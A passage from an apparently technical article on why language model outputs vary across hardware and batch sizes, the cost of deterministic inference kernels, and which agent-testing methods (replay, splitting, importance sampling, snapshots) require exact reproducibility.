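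Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size for *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Its answers to the same question typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both differences disappeared on that test and were small on the others. Their software, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits to save memory and does the calculations in 32.

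### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab proposed using *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they can't rearrange the work to suit the load. On a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved kernel.

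SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon added its own deterministic mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the average slowdown was 34% with the two faster of its three attention kernels. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works above temperature 0, because the user can give each request a seed that fixes its random choices. In September 2025, it didn't yet support models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest open models do. It also didn't guarantee identical results when more than two GPUs shared a model.

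Batch invariance alone doesn't ensure identical results on different hardware. Zhang, Ding and colleagues designed kernels that give identical results on different numbers of GPUs in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025). In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), identical results required the same GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs.

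The slowdown from making runs deterministic fell sharply in 2026. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that with batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs determinism can slow its whole batch by 56%. Its own method generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them, and redoes any that differ from the standard result. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed size. DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels to both train and run its model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead.

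Detent, from November 2026, comes closest to normal speed across several set-ups. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the server switches between them as the load changes, so Detent sets the choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. Without such a fix, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

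Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid deterministic tests of open models. Someone testing a commercial model over the internet still depends on the provider to make such tests possible.

### Exact replay or fresh continuations?

Whether a tester needs determinism depends on what the saved run is for. Reproducing an exact failure means getting the same sequence of actions again, which requires either a deterministic model and environment or a complete log of the model's messages and the tools' results. A log works with any model and is enough to show a developer what happened. But if the developer changes the message at step 40 to see whether the failure goes away, the model and a working environment have to produce everything after that step.

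Running the agent again is unlikely to reproduce the same history. Liu and colleagues checked 248 coding runs for states that matched an existing checkpoint. They found matching files in 91 cases but a matching history in only 2, partly because details such as timestamps and process numbers kept changing.

Sampling fresh continuations is less demanding, because the individual outputs don't have to match. The saved state must be right, and the model must have the same output distribution, which means the same model version, instructions, tools and temperature. Rounding makes little difference when the model samples at random. If it changes one token's probability from 1.00% to 1.01%, the chance of a failure that depends on that token rises by only 1% in relative terms.

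Determinism can make a test worse. If an agent runs at temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels and nothing in its environment is random, 3,000 runs of the same task will be identical, and the rule of three doesn't apply. In splitting, all the copies of a saved run would likewise take the same actions. If users then get the agent from an ordinary server, they will see variations that never appeared in the test, as with the 80 answers about Feynman.

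| Purpose or method | Needs exact replay? | What the tester has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing one failure | Yes | A complete log, or all seeds and settings with a deterministic system |
| Seed-controlled search, as in adaptive stress testing | Yes | The list of seeds |
| Monte Carlo sampling | No | The starting state |
| Splitting | No | A snapshot at each level |
| Branching with a changed message, as in DIVERT | No | A snapshot before the message |
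| Resampling to find the decisive step | No | Snapshots around the steps in question |
| Importance sampling | No | The probability of each token the agent wrote |

For importance sampling, the tester should record the altered model's probabilities during the run, because recalculating them later may give slightly different values. When Xin and colleagues had training software recalculate the probabilities of tokens a model had already written, only 1 to 48% matched exactly. These small errors compound over a long run, as other mismatches in the importance weights do.

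Adaptive stress testing needs exact replay only because the tester can't read the software's state, and so returns to earlier points by rerunning the software with the same seeds. A virtual-machine snapshot copies a program's state without anyone having to read it. By restoring snapshots, a tester could run a similar search on an agent even if its language model isn't deterministic.
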